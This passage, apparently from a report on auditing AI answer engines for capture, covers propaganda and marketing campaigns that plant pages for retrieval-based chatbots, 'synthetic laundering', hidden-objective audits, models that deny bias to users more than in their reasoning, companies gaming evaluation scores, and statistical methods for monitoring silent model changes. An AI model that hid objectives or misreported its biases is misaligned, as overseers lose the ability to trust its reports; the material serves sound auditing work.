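The evidence for a general move to the right is weaker than the headlines suggest. The smallest counts that fit the description are about 21 questions moving right and 14 moving left, and tossing a coin for each question would produce a split at least that uneven about 31% of the time. The pattern by topic is more informative than the total, and it suggests that an operator can shift a model's answers without controlling the direction of the shift. Because most questions of this kind have no correct answer, the test cannot show capture under the working definition.

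### Planted sources

Many AI systems search the web before they answer, and anyone can publish pages for them to find. Marketers call getting a page into AI answers generative engine optimisation (GEO). Researchers at the British think tank Demos call it "RAG poisoning" when the aim is to spread falsehoods. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means writing answers from retrieved pages.

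Carl Miller, Hannah Perry and Flynn Devine studied one such campaign for Demos in *GEO for Geopolitics* (2026). Miller (2026) summarises the findings in *AI Manipulation*, and Al Jazeera's *باحثون للجزيرة نت* describes the method. The researchers chose the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it, and the US and the EU have sanctioned it. The researchers took 50 claims from ten of its articles, such as one that Ukraine was turning dead soldiers into meat products, and wrote 600 questions in the style of ordinary users, in English, French and German. They put each question to five models and collected 3,000 answers.

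| What the answer did | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Served the campaign, by endorsing its claims, repeating them uncritically or treating them as a legitimate side of a debate | 16.6% |
| Discussed the topic without revealing that the source was under sanctions | 30.9% |
| Rejected or rebutted the claim to some degree | 52% |

The models differed widely. Grok 4.20 did best, with a full rebuttal in more than half of its answers, so whatever xAI's prompts had done to Grok's politics, they had not made it unusually open to this campaign. Mistral Small rarely exposed the material as misleading. GPT-4.1 Mini was the most likely to treat the foundation as credible, in 12% of its answers. (That must be a narrower category than the 16.6%, since the highest rate can't be below the average.)

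The 3,000 answers concern only 50 claims from one organisation, so they are far from independent. If answers about the same claim had a correlation of 0.3, the study would carry about as much information as 160 independent answers, and the 16.6% would have a margin of error of roughly 6 percentage points.

*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that the companies objected to the study's choice of models. OpenAI said it had retired the model in the study and had offered it only through the API, not in ChatGPT. Mistral distinguished its raw models from its finished product, which has reasoning and context scanning built in. These are fair objections to any claim about what ChatGPT's users see. They matter less to whether planted pages can change a model's answers, but the study has a problem on that question too.

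A citation shows that a page was available to the system, but not that the page changed the answer. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a hostile post on a personal blog, makes the related point that the Demos test cannot distinguish a claim the model had just retrieved from one it remembered from training. The 437 links to the campaign's sites make retrieval likely in many cases, but a model that had already learned the story in training might have repeated it even without them.

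### Whether missing sources matter more than planted ones

Another explanation, from Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, is that chatbots cite propaganda sites mainly because of data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots on claims from the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites. The company NewsGuard had reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov and colleagues objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of prompts and had counted answers as repeating a claim even when they flagged it as disinformation. They gave each chatbot 13 prompts, four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site.

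Of the 34 answers with Pravda citations, 14 came from NewsGuard's prompts and 20 from prompts about details that appeared only in Pravda stories. None came from the three prompts about well-known falsehoods that reputable outlets had debunked. The argument is that if Russia had broadly influenced the chatbots, Pravda citations should have turned up across all the topics.

The argument works against the idea that propaganda has corrupted chatbots in general, but it is much weaker against the idea that planted stories influence chatbots' answers on the subjects they target. Nobody else reports an event that never happened, so whoever invents a story also creates the data void around it. Alyukov and colleagues accept that some voids may be artificial, and an article in Lawfare by a NewsGuard author describes how a story can saturate fringe outlets until AI systems summarise it. The study by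 Alyukov and colleagues also rests on 13 prompts, only three of them about well-known claims, and almost all the Pravda citations came from one chatbot, Microsoft's Copilot.

The choice of questions probably accounts for much of the disagreement over rates. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) drew all its questions from known data voids. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated the contested claim in about 70% of 128 answers, but many of those answers attributed the claim or cast doubt on it. The share of all answers that presented it as true works out at about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral. Ordinary users rarely ask about such topics, so none of these figures estimates how often they encounter propaganda.

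A tester can separate the two explanations by controlling which pages the system reads. The tester turns off the system's search and gives it the question with a planted page, a reliable page, both or neither. Unrelated pages of similar length replace any page left out. The results might look like this.

| Pages supplied (invented figures) | Answers that repeat the claim as true |
|---|---|
| Neither | 4% |
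| Planted page only | 45% |
| Reliable page only | 2% |
| Both | 9% |

Here both sides would be right. The planted page causes the error, because the claim almost disappears without it, and adding a reliable page would prevent most of the errors. If the figure for "neither" had been 40%, the model would probably have learned the claim in training or taken it from the wording of the question. If the figure for "both" had stayed at 45%, publishing better sources would not help.

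GDI tried the simplest version of this test by excluding 191 suspect sites from Claude's searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the exclusion, and for only 1 with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed between the two conditions, at 10 and 13. GDI rightly says that the sample is too small to show a difference. With 34 answers in each condition, the margin of error is over 20 percentage points, so the test could have missed a large effect in either direction. If removing the sites changed the verdict on 30% of questions, a tester would need about 230 questions to reliably detect a net fall in agreement of 10 points.

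Removal can also fail because of "synthetic laundering", which Miller describes as a campaign spreading one source's material across many sites so that it appears to come from several sources. If copies survive on sites outside the list, the answer may not change even though the campaign caused it, and more data won't fix this. The tester should therefore search for distinctive phrases from the planted page and exclude the copies as well.

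Each condition needs repeated runs. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, and the answers ranged from "no evidence" to a flat yes. A tester who asked once before removing the pages and once after could have seen a change in either direction, or none, by chance. The wording matters too, so the test should include a neutral question, such as who controls the village.

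A system may have read pages that it doesn't link to. In GDI's test, Claude searched in two ways, only one of which produced citations. Testers should also save the answers and the cited pages before they contact the operator. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a DuckDuckGo spokesperson said the company fixes flagged answers "continuously", which helps users but removes the evidence.

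Changing the language of a question can also change the sources. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) reports a study by NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga, which put 54 questions about Latvia's parliamentary election to four AI systems in three languages. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited at least one source that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% in English and 4% in Latvian. A baseline in one language would have missed most of this. But the result does not show that anyone planted pages for AI systems to find, because Russian state media would make up a larger share of the Russian-language web anyway.

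Planted pages can lower accuracy, but they do not amount to capture on their own, because there is no particular reason for them to raise the operator's own score. If the operator rewards the system for confident answers with many citations, however, planted pages are an easy way to get both. The score would then rise as accuracy fell, even if the operator had no wish to help the propagandist.

### Commercial influence

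Companies have the same opportunity as governments, and vendors sell tools to help them use it. The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* found generative engine optimization (GEO) tools on Chinese shopping sites, priced at about $520 to $4,765 for three months. One provider claimed more than 200 clients and guaranteed a place in the top three on any AI platform, but these sales claims aren't evidence that the service works.

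In Daily Maverick, Felix Norton, who sells generative engine optimization (GEO) services in South Africa, describes an accidental experiment. He joked on LinkedIn that he was the country's leading expert on GEO. Three days later, he writes, Google's AI Overviews repeated the claim and cited his post. This is one anecdote from someone with a service to sell, but the method is sound, because if a claim appears on only one page, any answer that contains it must have got it from there. Testers should choose a harmless claim and take it down afterwards.

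A tester can find out whether a system favours a particular company by swapping the name in otherwise identical questions. The registered study that Loi summarised did this with political organisations. For the energy company, the library could write 200 questions about fines, complaints and accidents, and ask each one about both the owner and a rival with a similar record. Suppose the system leaves out the damaging fact in 32% of answers about the owner and 12% of answers about the rival.

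The 20-point gap is far too large for chance, but it could have several causes. The library can narrow them down in three steps:

1. It turns off the search, supplies an invented regulator's report, and changes only the company's name. If the gap disappears, it came from the pages that the system had been finding.
2. If the gap remains, the library repeats the test through the API without the operator's system prompt. If the gap now disappears, it came from the instructions.
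3. If the gap still remains, the model probably learned to treat the name differently in training.

The library should use several rivals and some made-up companies, because a model's training data may contain information about a real company that conflicts with the invented report.

Product recommendations need a different measure, since there is no record of which smartwatch is best. The library can give the system five identical specifications under five brand names, shuffle the order every time, and count how often it recommends each one first. If the names have no effect, each brand should come first in about 20% of answers. A brand that comes first in 45% is benefiting from its name, though the cause may only be that the web contains more praise for it.

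Paid placement, in which a brand pays the operator, is the hardest of these to prove from outside, because a contract and a quirk of the ranking can produce the same answers. Knowing when a deal was signed helps. If a brand signed in May, the library can compare how the system treated that brand in April and June with how it treated brands that signed no deal. The library should count labelled advertisements separately, because an advert beside an unchanged answer is a declared commercial arrangement, whereas a change in the answer itself needs an explanation.

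### Training

If a model still repeats a false claim in response to a neutral question, with search turned off and the system prompt removed, it probably learned the claim in training. Outsiders seldom know what data a model was trained on, but they can sometimes find clues.

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training data. It then gave the opening sentence of a known article to Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open model that has not been tuned to be a chatbot, to see whether the model would write the rest.

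The archive held only 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024, but about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab could not test whether models had memorised these articles, because Llama's knowledge cutoff is December 2023. It did find that Llama reproduced an older article almost word for word. The article, by the Russian state outlet RT, was about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times in 2023.

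However, a site's presence in the archive did not guarantee that the model could reproduce its text. Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them. Pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, mostly reached the archive without their text, which loads only when a browser runs the page's code.

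The evidence shows only that some state propaganda reached the training data of one model, which is now old. This is narrower than DFRLab's conclusion that propaganda has already compromised the training data of language models. Reciting an article also doesn't show that a model treats it as true. A better test would be to ask the model neutral questions about the laboratories and compare its answers with those of a model trained without the article, but this would take a developer's resources.

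A model can also acquire a bias when its developer tunes it on particular answers or rewards. Researchers have studied how to find such a bias with audits for hidden objectives, in which they train a model to pursue an aim it does not reveal, then ask investigators who don't know the aim to discover it. The investigators can question the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. Those with access to the data and the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) have sometimes found the aim, while conversation alone has been much less reliable.

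These audits cannot yet certify that a model has no hidden objective, because investigators who find nothing may have missed one. A planted objective is also a convenient test case, because someone knows it exists and can confirm when investigators have found it. Faults that arise in ordinary training may look different, and the detector in the study by Wen and colleagues was far better at catching planted faults than ones that arose this way.

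Capture may have no objective behind it, because repeatedly shipping the highest-scoring candidate can lower accuracy on its own. Evidence of this would be in the record of which candidates the operator rejected and how accurate they were.

### What an outsider can test

| Suspected cause | What an outsider can do | What takes the operator's help |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Replay published or leaked prompts through the API, and compare the product with the bare model | Confirm which prompt was live, and who changed it |
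| Planted sources | Supply chosen pages with the search off, change the language, and trace copied phrases | See which pages the live system read but did not cite |
| Commercial influence | Swap names in questions and documents, and compare dates | Read contracts and ranking rules |
| Training | Search public archives, and test open base models | Search the real training data, compare rejected candidates, and examine the weights |

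Outside tests are usually better at identifying the route than at identifying the person responsible. The name swap might show that the energy company's instructions cause the soft answers about its fines, but the library would still not know whether the owner asked for soft answers.

### Why intent often stays unproved

In the first Grok episode, everyone agreed that a prompt change had caused the blocking. But the explanation that an employee had acted alone came from xAI, and outsiders had no approval records or internal messages to check it against. A company that had ordered the change and regretted the publicity could have given the same explanation as a company that was telling the truth.

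Public statements can help show whether a change was intended. Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke", and said in July 2025 that he was "working on fixing" this. That is much better evidence of intent than a pattern in the answers, and it makes an accidental shift to the right hard to believe. It does not show that he intended each change, and he presumably did not intend the answers that moved left.

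The intent of whoever plants the sources can be easier to prove, because campaigns leave contracts and plans behind. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website that posed as an American think tank and published a hundred reports in nine days. Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the Quincy Institute, found that an advertising firm had built the site and that the Israeli government had paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. The Cipher Brief cites leaked Russian documents describing plans to influence the sources AI systems use. Such documents are good evidence of intent but not of effect, since, as Alyukov and colleagues note, those running Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

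Technical traces are more ambiguous. The Demos researchers found that 98% of the campaign pages they audited had a setting that let AI crawlers extract unlimited text, and took this as a sign of deliberate design. The flyingpenguin post replies that a standard plugin for WordPress, the popular publishing software, adds this setting by default, and that Demos's own page about the report has it too. If so, the setting is very weak evidence of who was targeting AI systems.

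None of this shows what the operator intended. An operator whose system repeats planted claims may be careless, short of money or unaware. How the operator responds after someone reports the problem is often the best evidence of intent available to outsiders. If the energy company receives the library's list of 36 wrong answers about the company, corrects similar errors about its rivals and leaves those 36 in place for months, ignorance is no longer a plausible explanation.

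## Monitoring a live system from inside and outside

The library knew when to test the energy company's answer engine because the operator had announced its June release. But many changes to live systems are unannounced, so a tester who measures in March and again in June may see the combined effect of several changes, or miss a fall in accuracy that began in April and ended in May.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scores nine companies that sell access to their own models on how well they disclose changes to those models. All nine give their models dated or versioned names, but none gives outsiders a way to check that the model behind an API is the one its published safety tests describe. The name deepseek-chat stayed the same through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Seven of the companies also run a chatbot, and none discloses which dated version the chatbot uses.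 Small differences between the companies' scores mean little because one person did the scoring, though a co-author later audited the evidence.

Operators can miss changes in their own systems too. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, mention infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. If a bug lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points on 16% of requests, average accuracy would fall by only 3.2 points.

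### What to run and what to record

Monitoring requires a test that takes little effort and can be run often, as well as a more reliable test that takes more effort. The library might use this schedule.

| When | What the library runs | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | A few fixed prompts | Whether anything has changed |
| Every week | 100 protected questions, drawn at random from the 1,000 | A fall in accuracy that builds up over several weeks |
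| Every three months, and after any known change | All the questions, with both scores and the beneficiary check | How large the fall is, and who gains from it |

For every answer, the library saves the exact question, the full reply, the time, and copies of the cited pages. It also records the displayed model name, the account, language, location and settings, and which versions of the judge and the answer key it used. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) recommends tracking the length of answers and their similarity to earlier ones, because some changes produce no error message.

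The operator can record much more, including the instructions, source list, filters and model used for each request. It can also keep the old version running and run a sample of users' questions through both versions, a same-day comparison that outsiders can rarely make.

Personalised answers make sampling harder. CounterPunch describes an MIT study from February 2026 in which chatbots gave less accurate answers to users with weaker English, less formal education or origins outside the United States. A library that tests only from its own office would miss these differences.

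Location can matter as well. In *When chatbots become 'answer engines'*, Mehmeti (2026) describes a 2025 study she led for a Kosovo organisation. The team put 100 questions about Kosovo, the Western Balkans and other disputed territories to ChatGPT, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and the Russian chatbot Alice. It used a separate account for each topic and a new chat for each question so earlier answers could not influence later ones. Most answers were broadly accurate, but Alice did worst and refused most often.

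The team then asked three of the questions, in English, from six Balkan countries. ChatGPT and DeepSeek gave fairly stable answers. Alice replied in Russian in some countries and refused to answer in others. Chance is unlikely to explain a switch of language, but it could explain smaller differences in wording, because chatbots often vary that much between runs in the same place. If the team asked each question only once per country, it had just 18 answers from each chatbot. The library should therefore ask each question several times from every location.

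The library also needs enough accounts, because operators often test a new version on a small share of users first. If 10% of users get the new version at random, three accounts have a 27% chance of including at least one that gets it, and 20 accounts have an 88% chance. The people running the library should also report results by account, since the average can hide a drop on a few of them. Each week they should assign questions to accounts at random and keep the mix of languages and regions constant, so that a change in the mix is not mistaken for a change in the system.

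### The trouble with testing every week

Suppose the library runs a test at the 5% level every week on a system that never changes. If the weekly results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. On average, the library would get between two and three false alarms a year.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by 52 and test each week at roughly the 0.1% level. This keeps the chance of a false alarm below 5% for the whole year, but it makes each test very insensitive. The invented change record listed 91% of answers as correct and allowed a fall of 3 points, so up to 12% of answers may be false or missing. With 100 questions a week, the stricter test would raise an alarm only at 24 or more such failures. A system whose failure rate had doubled from 9% to 18% would reach that number in fewer than one week in ten.

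### Adding up the evidence with e-values

A better method carries evidence over from one week to the next, like a running bet against the claim that the system is still within its limit. The library starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it each week by a number called an e-value, calculated from that week's results. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) defines an e-value as a number that is never negative and whose average is at most 1 if the claim is true. The stake therefore does not grow, on average, while the system is within its limit.

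For a count of failures, the library can use

e = (q₁/q₀)ᵏ × ((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where n is the number of questions, k the number of failures, q₀ the highest failure rate that the record allows, and q₁ the rate that the library bets on. With q₀ at 12% and q₁ at 18%, each failure multiplies the stake by 1.5, and each correct answer multiplies it by about 0.932. If the true failure rate is exactly 12%, the average multiplier is 0.12 × 1.5 + 0.88 × 0.932, which is 1. If the rate is lower, the average is below 1.

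The current stake is the running product of the e-values, and the library raises an alarm when it reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%. By Ville's inequality, a system within its limit has at most a 5% chance of ever pushing the stake to 20, however long the monitoring goes on. The library can therefore check the stake at any time. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) points out that such checks don't inflate the rate of false alarms.

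Here is an invented run that starts just after an update.

| Week | Failures in 100 questions | E-value | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| 2 | 14 | 0.67 | 1.89 |
| 3 | 18 | 4.52 | 8.52 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.74 | 14.9 |
| 5 | 17 | 2.81 | 41.7 |

The alarm comes in week 5. An ordinary weekly test at the 5% level needs 19 failures to trigger, so it would not have triggered in any of the five weeks, even though the system failed on 16.4% of the questions over that period.

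The bet is insensitive to smaller falls. It breaks even at a failure rate of just under 15%, so a system that fails 14% of the time will usually shrink the stake even though it is over its limit. The library can deal with this by splitting its stake between bets on several rates, since the combined bet is still fair.

A long healthy period causes a worse problem because the stake keeps shrinking. After ten weeks with 9 failures each, it would be less than a trillionth of its original size. If an update then raised the failure rate to 18%, the alarm would typically take about 20 weeks to go off. To avoid this, the library can divide its stake into 52 equal parts and start betting with a new one each week. A part that starts in the week of the update has to grow 1,040-fold to raise the alarm by itself, which takes about five weeks at an 18% failure rate. A single stake started that week would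 take about two weeks, but the library would have to know when the update was coming.

The guarantee covers accuracy on the library's 1,000 questions, and extends to similar questions only as far as the 1,000 are representative of them. The weekly runs also use up the questions. After 22 weeks, the library will have sent about 90% of them to the operator's servers at least once, so it has to keep adding new ones from its reserve.

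In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) tried a more flexible version, in which a small neural network uses earlier answers to learn how to bet. They removed the safety training from three open models and monitored how toxic the models' output was. For the Llama model, the test detected even the most subtly altered copies in almost 80% of trials, using up to 2,000 samples. It raised false alarms on unchanged models less than 5% of the time. Testers can also set a tolerance so that the test ignores shifts too small to matter.

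### Detecting a silent change from outside

Accuracy tests take weeks, but a tester can often detect a change within a day by comparing samples of the system's output from two dates.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, had models continue short extracts from Wikipedia, using 25 prompts and about ten samples per prompt. Their test lines up pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they match. It then calculates

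difference = similarity among old answers + similarity among new answers − 2 × similarity between old and new

If old answers match each other at 30% of positions, new answers match each other at 30%, and old answers match new ones at 22%, the difference is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.22 = 0.16. To see whether chance could produce that difference, the tester shuffles the "old" and "new" labels many times and checks how often the shuffled difference is at least as large.

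The test had a median power of 77.4% against alterations such as watermarking and quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money. The researchers tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 produced output that differed from that of Meta's own release. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

However, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later found that the test's power to detect quantized versions of smaller models stayed below 20%. It also found large differences between copies of the same model, even at a reputable host, because the hosts ran different software. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore compares a service with a range of legitimate set-ups, measuring how unusual each returned text would be for the advertised model. A change of settings makes text look unusual at some levels of randomness but not others,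 whereas text from a substitute model tends to look unusual at all of them. An audit takes 200 requests and costs under $0.16 in API charges, but the tester needs a copy of the advertised model to score the text, so the method can't be used on closed models.

Continuous monitoring needs even cheaper tests. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent each service the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. A year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. They tracked 189 services for over four months and found 11 likely changes among the 71 services of one host and 9 among the 14 of another. But only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, return these probabilities.

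The 2026 method from Chauvin and colleagues needs only the model's output text. The tester finds "border inputs", prompts for which two words are equally likely to come first when randomness is turned down to zero. An unchanged model gives each word about half the time, but even a tiny change usually breaks the tie, so the model always gives the same word. Three samples from one prompt are weak evidence of a change, because an unchanged model will give the same word all three times in a quarter of checks. With five prompts, an unchanged model will do this on every prompt in only about one in 1,000 checks.

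The team monitored 53 services every day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched a public changelog, which showed that the host, Together AI, had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. The paper speculates that two others may be related to a similar redirection.

None of these methods shows that a system got worse, but a positive result is a good reason to run the full accuracy test early. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) found little association between its audit signals and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, although a strong reading on one signal coincided with worse results on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks.

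The methods also work on APIs, where the tester controls the settings. If a chatbot searches the web and remembers its users, its answers will vary for many reasons unrelated to capture. For such a chatbot, the library can track cruder signs, such as answer length, refusal rate, and cited sites.

### Dating a change in a feed

A social media feed gives no answers to mark, so researchers look for the date on which its behaviour shifted. One common way is to fit a trend with a jump in it:

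y = a + bt + δ × (1 if t ≥ τ, otherwise 0)

Here y could be the logarithm of an account's daily views, t is the day, τ is a possible date for the change, and δ is the size of the jump. The tester tries every τ and keeps the one that fits best. Because the tester searches hundreds of dates, a jump found this way must be larger to be as convincing as a jump on a date chosen in advance.

Graham and Andrejevic looked for a shift of this kind on X, Elon Musk's social network. Their data covered 1 January to 25 October 2024, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *The X algorithm rewarded Elon Musk and Republicans*. They found a break in mid-July, around the day Musk endorsed Donald Trump for president. According to Graham, views of Musk's posts then rose by 138%, likes by 186% and retweets by 238%, far more than for other accounts. Republican-leaning accounts also gained more visibility than Democrat-leaning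 ones.

Musk made his endorsement on 13 July, just after someone tried to assassinate Trump, so a jump in engagement at that date could reflect a change in the algorithm or a surge of public interest. Infopackets' *X Boosted Elon Musk's Posts, Researchers Suggest* adds that engagement rose for all the political accounts, possibly because the election was approaching. Graham's own figures also suggest greater public interest. Views grew 2.4-fold and retweets 3.4-fold, so retweets per view rose by about 42%. Showing the posts to more people would not by itself raise that rate, although an algorithm that picked more sympathetic viewers could.

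Tech Policy Press' *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* calls the findings preliminary, and that seems right. They are a reason to ask X for its records from that week, but they don't show that anyone adjusted the feed.

A monitor can collect better evidence by setting up accounts in advance. If 20 accounts follow the same balanced list and never like or share anything, the proportion of their feeds that goes to each politician measures exposure directly. The feed may still respond to what other users like, so the monitor should compare posts that drew similar early engagement. It would also need a protected baseline, fixed beforehand, before it could classify a shift in exposure as capture.

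### What a single audit can show

A single audit, even a large one, cannot detect capture. CounterPunch reports that the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, working with 22 public service outlets in 18 countries, found in October 2025 that popular AI assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time. The rate is alarming, but one audit cannot show whether it was rising or falling.

A second round would show the direction of change only if its questions were about as hard as the first round's and its markers were about as strict. To check the strictness, the organisers could have the markers grade some of the old answers mixed in with the new ones, much as the library regrades old answers when its judge changes. Because public broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, an outsider should also check a sample of the marks.

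### Who can get the data

Operators can forbid outside monitoring in their terms. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies have terms that restrict benchmarking or plausibly could. Cohere's terms mention benchmarking explicitly, even though Cohere had one of the two best scores for disclosure. The other five ban customers from using their services to compete with them, a ban that might apply more clearly to a rival's tests than to a library's. Anthropic used a clause of this kind to cut off OpenAI's access in July 2025, and news reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test in good faith.

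In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. It applies only to services that the European Commission has designated, and the threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can argue that the article covers an AI summary on a designated search engine's results page. But the operator of a stand-alone chatbot doesn't have to give them data under the article unless the Commission designates the chatbot or its search function.

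The most useful records to request for a test of capture would be three that no outside test can reconstruct: the dates of updates, the own-policy scores before and after each one, and the candidates the operator rejected.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, use a mathematical model to explain why operators rarely volunteer this kind of access. In the model, a company decides how open to be and how much harm to prevent, and a regulator needs evidence to punish it. The company discloses only the required minimum, because disclosing more costs money and makes a penalty more likely. In their worked example, the chance of harm is 37% when customers are locked in and nobody else can audit. It falls to 27% when customers can switch more easily, and to zero when independent auditors also get access. These numbers come from invented settings, so the zero is not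 a forecast. In the model, outside audits can work even if customers have no bargaining power.

### Who checks the monitor

An operator that pays for its own monitoring may expect something in return. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated an evaluator that takes fees from the companies it evaluates. Six companies could pay to submit several versions of a model, keep the best score, and get early information about how new tests would be scored. The companies followed fixed rules in one form of the simulation, and language models made their decisions in the other.

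The simulation doesn't settle whether paid evaluation concentrates the market. Concentration, measured as the sum of the companies' squared market shares, rose by 0.041 over 30 runs with fixed rules and fell by 0.029 over two runs with language models. The rise could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.20), and two runs are far too few to establish a fall.

Another of its results, more relevant to monitoring, is that the gap between published scores and users' satisfaction widened slightly in both runs with language models. Two runs are weak evidence here too, but the gap can widen without any dishonesty, because the best of several noisy scores is usually a lucky one. As a real precedent, Dave and colleagues cite Meta's private testing of 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. The library avoids this problem if it scores only versions that ship and publishes every score.

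Even an unpaid monitor can become complacent. For *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) ran workshops in which 21 people audited a search engine. After participants came to trust the more convincing of two ranking systems, they looked less critically at its results and missed some manipulation. Similarly, a monitor who has rated 40 weeks in a row as good may read the 41st week's results less closely.

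The library can test for this the way Kaplan calibrated a drift monitor, by feeding it changes of known size. A colleague secretly adds ten wrong answers to a week's batch. The library counts how many the markers catch, then removes all ten from the real tally. If the markers miss half, the monitor is much less sensitive than its statistics suggest. An outside body should also re-mark a random sample each quarter. The library's funding should be fixed in advance, and no funder should be able to delay publication.

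### What to do when the alarm goes off

Different alarms call for different responses. Abraham and Bucknall would require a full re-evaluation when a system's abilities or refusals change substantially, updated documentation when its output drifts, and a logged disclosure whenever the operator changes a component such as the system prompt. They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations.

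For a fall in accuracy, the library and the operator should agree on a procedure before monitoring starts:

1. The library repeats the test within two days on 500 questions from its reserve. It also regrades some older answers, in case the judge has changed. If both tests have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and use independent questions, a healthy system will fail both at most once in 400 times.
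2. The operator freezes the system. It ships nothing new except urgent security fixes, and it keeps the current model, instructions, source list and logs.
3. If the second test confirms the fall, the operator rolls back to the last version that passed. If the old version has serious faults of its own, the operator can restore it for a random tenth of users who agree to take part, which still allows a comparison on the same days.
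4. If the two sides disagree about the cause, they refer the case to an outside adjudicator, who sees the questions, the marks and the operator's documents and chooses among the five verdicts. They should name this person before monitoring begins. After an alarm, the operator wants it to be false, and the library has its own reputation to defend.
5. The library publishes the result on a date fixed in advance, even if the operator refuses to cooperate. It publishes false alarms as well, so that readers can judge how often the monitor is wrong. If the fall was real, the operator corrects the answers and notifies the users who received them, as far as its logs allow.

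## Measuring effects on the people who use the system

All the tests so far examine what a system writes. But a system's accuracy can stay the same while people catch fewer of its errors and so come to believe more falsehoods, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

Let a be the share of answers that are correct and c the share of wrong answers that users catch. If users never reject a correct answer, the share of questions on which they end up misinformed is

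(1 − a)(1 − c)

Suppose an answer engine is right 91% of the time both before and after an update, but the update hides the source links behind a button. If users caught 40% of the wrong answers before the update and catch 10% now, the share of all answers that are wrong and uncaught rises from 5.4% to 8.1%. With the links still in view, accuracy would have had to fall to 86.5% to cause the same increase. The update would not change the engine's score on the library's 1,000 questions.

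Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that a search engine returns documents and leaves readers to judge them, whereas a chatbot gives one finished answer, which makes judging it optional. They call the result "epistemia", a condition in which plausible wording takes the place of checking. Asking the system whether it is biased is a poor substitute for checking. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models denied a bias more often in their replies to users than in their written reasoning.

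The argument is theoretical, so a tester needs experiments on people. Their results can serve as protected baselines.

### Testing people after the system is gone

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes a protocol for finding out whether checking claims with AI makes people better or worse at checking claims alone. It has five steps:

1. Everyone judges a set of true and false claims without AI, which gives a starting level.
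2. The researchers randomly assign each person to one of four activities. In answer-first practice, the AI gives its verdict before the person judges. In evidence-first practice, the person sees the evidence and judges before the AI reveals the same verdict. The third group practises with the same sources and no AI, and the fourth does something unrelated for the same length of time.
3. The two AI groups judge fresh claims, with the AI switched on or off at random.
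4. After a delay of perhaps 7 to 14 days, everyone judges new claims without AI. The same rules on ordinary web search apply to all four groups.
5. The researchers tell participants which claims were false and give them reliable sources.

The claims in the fourth step have to be new, or the test would partly measure memory of the AI's earlier verdicts. The main estimate is the Epistemic Transfer Effect:

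ETE = delayed accuracy after one kind of practice − delayed accuracy after another

The third step gives a second estimate, which Trattner calls Tool-Removal Cost:

TRC = accuracy with the AI switched on − accuracy with it switched off

Despite its name, TRC doesn't measure lost skill. It measures how much the AI helps at that moment.

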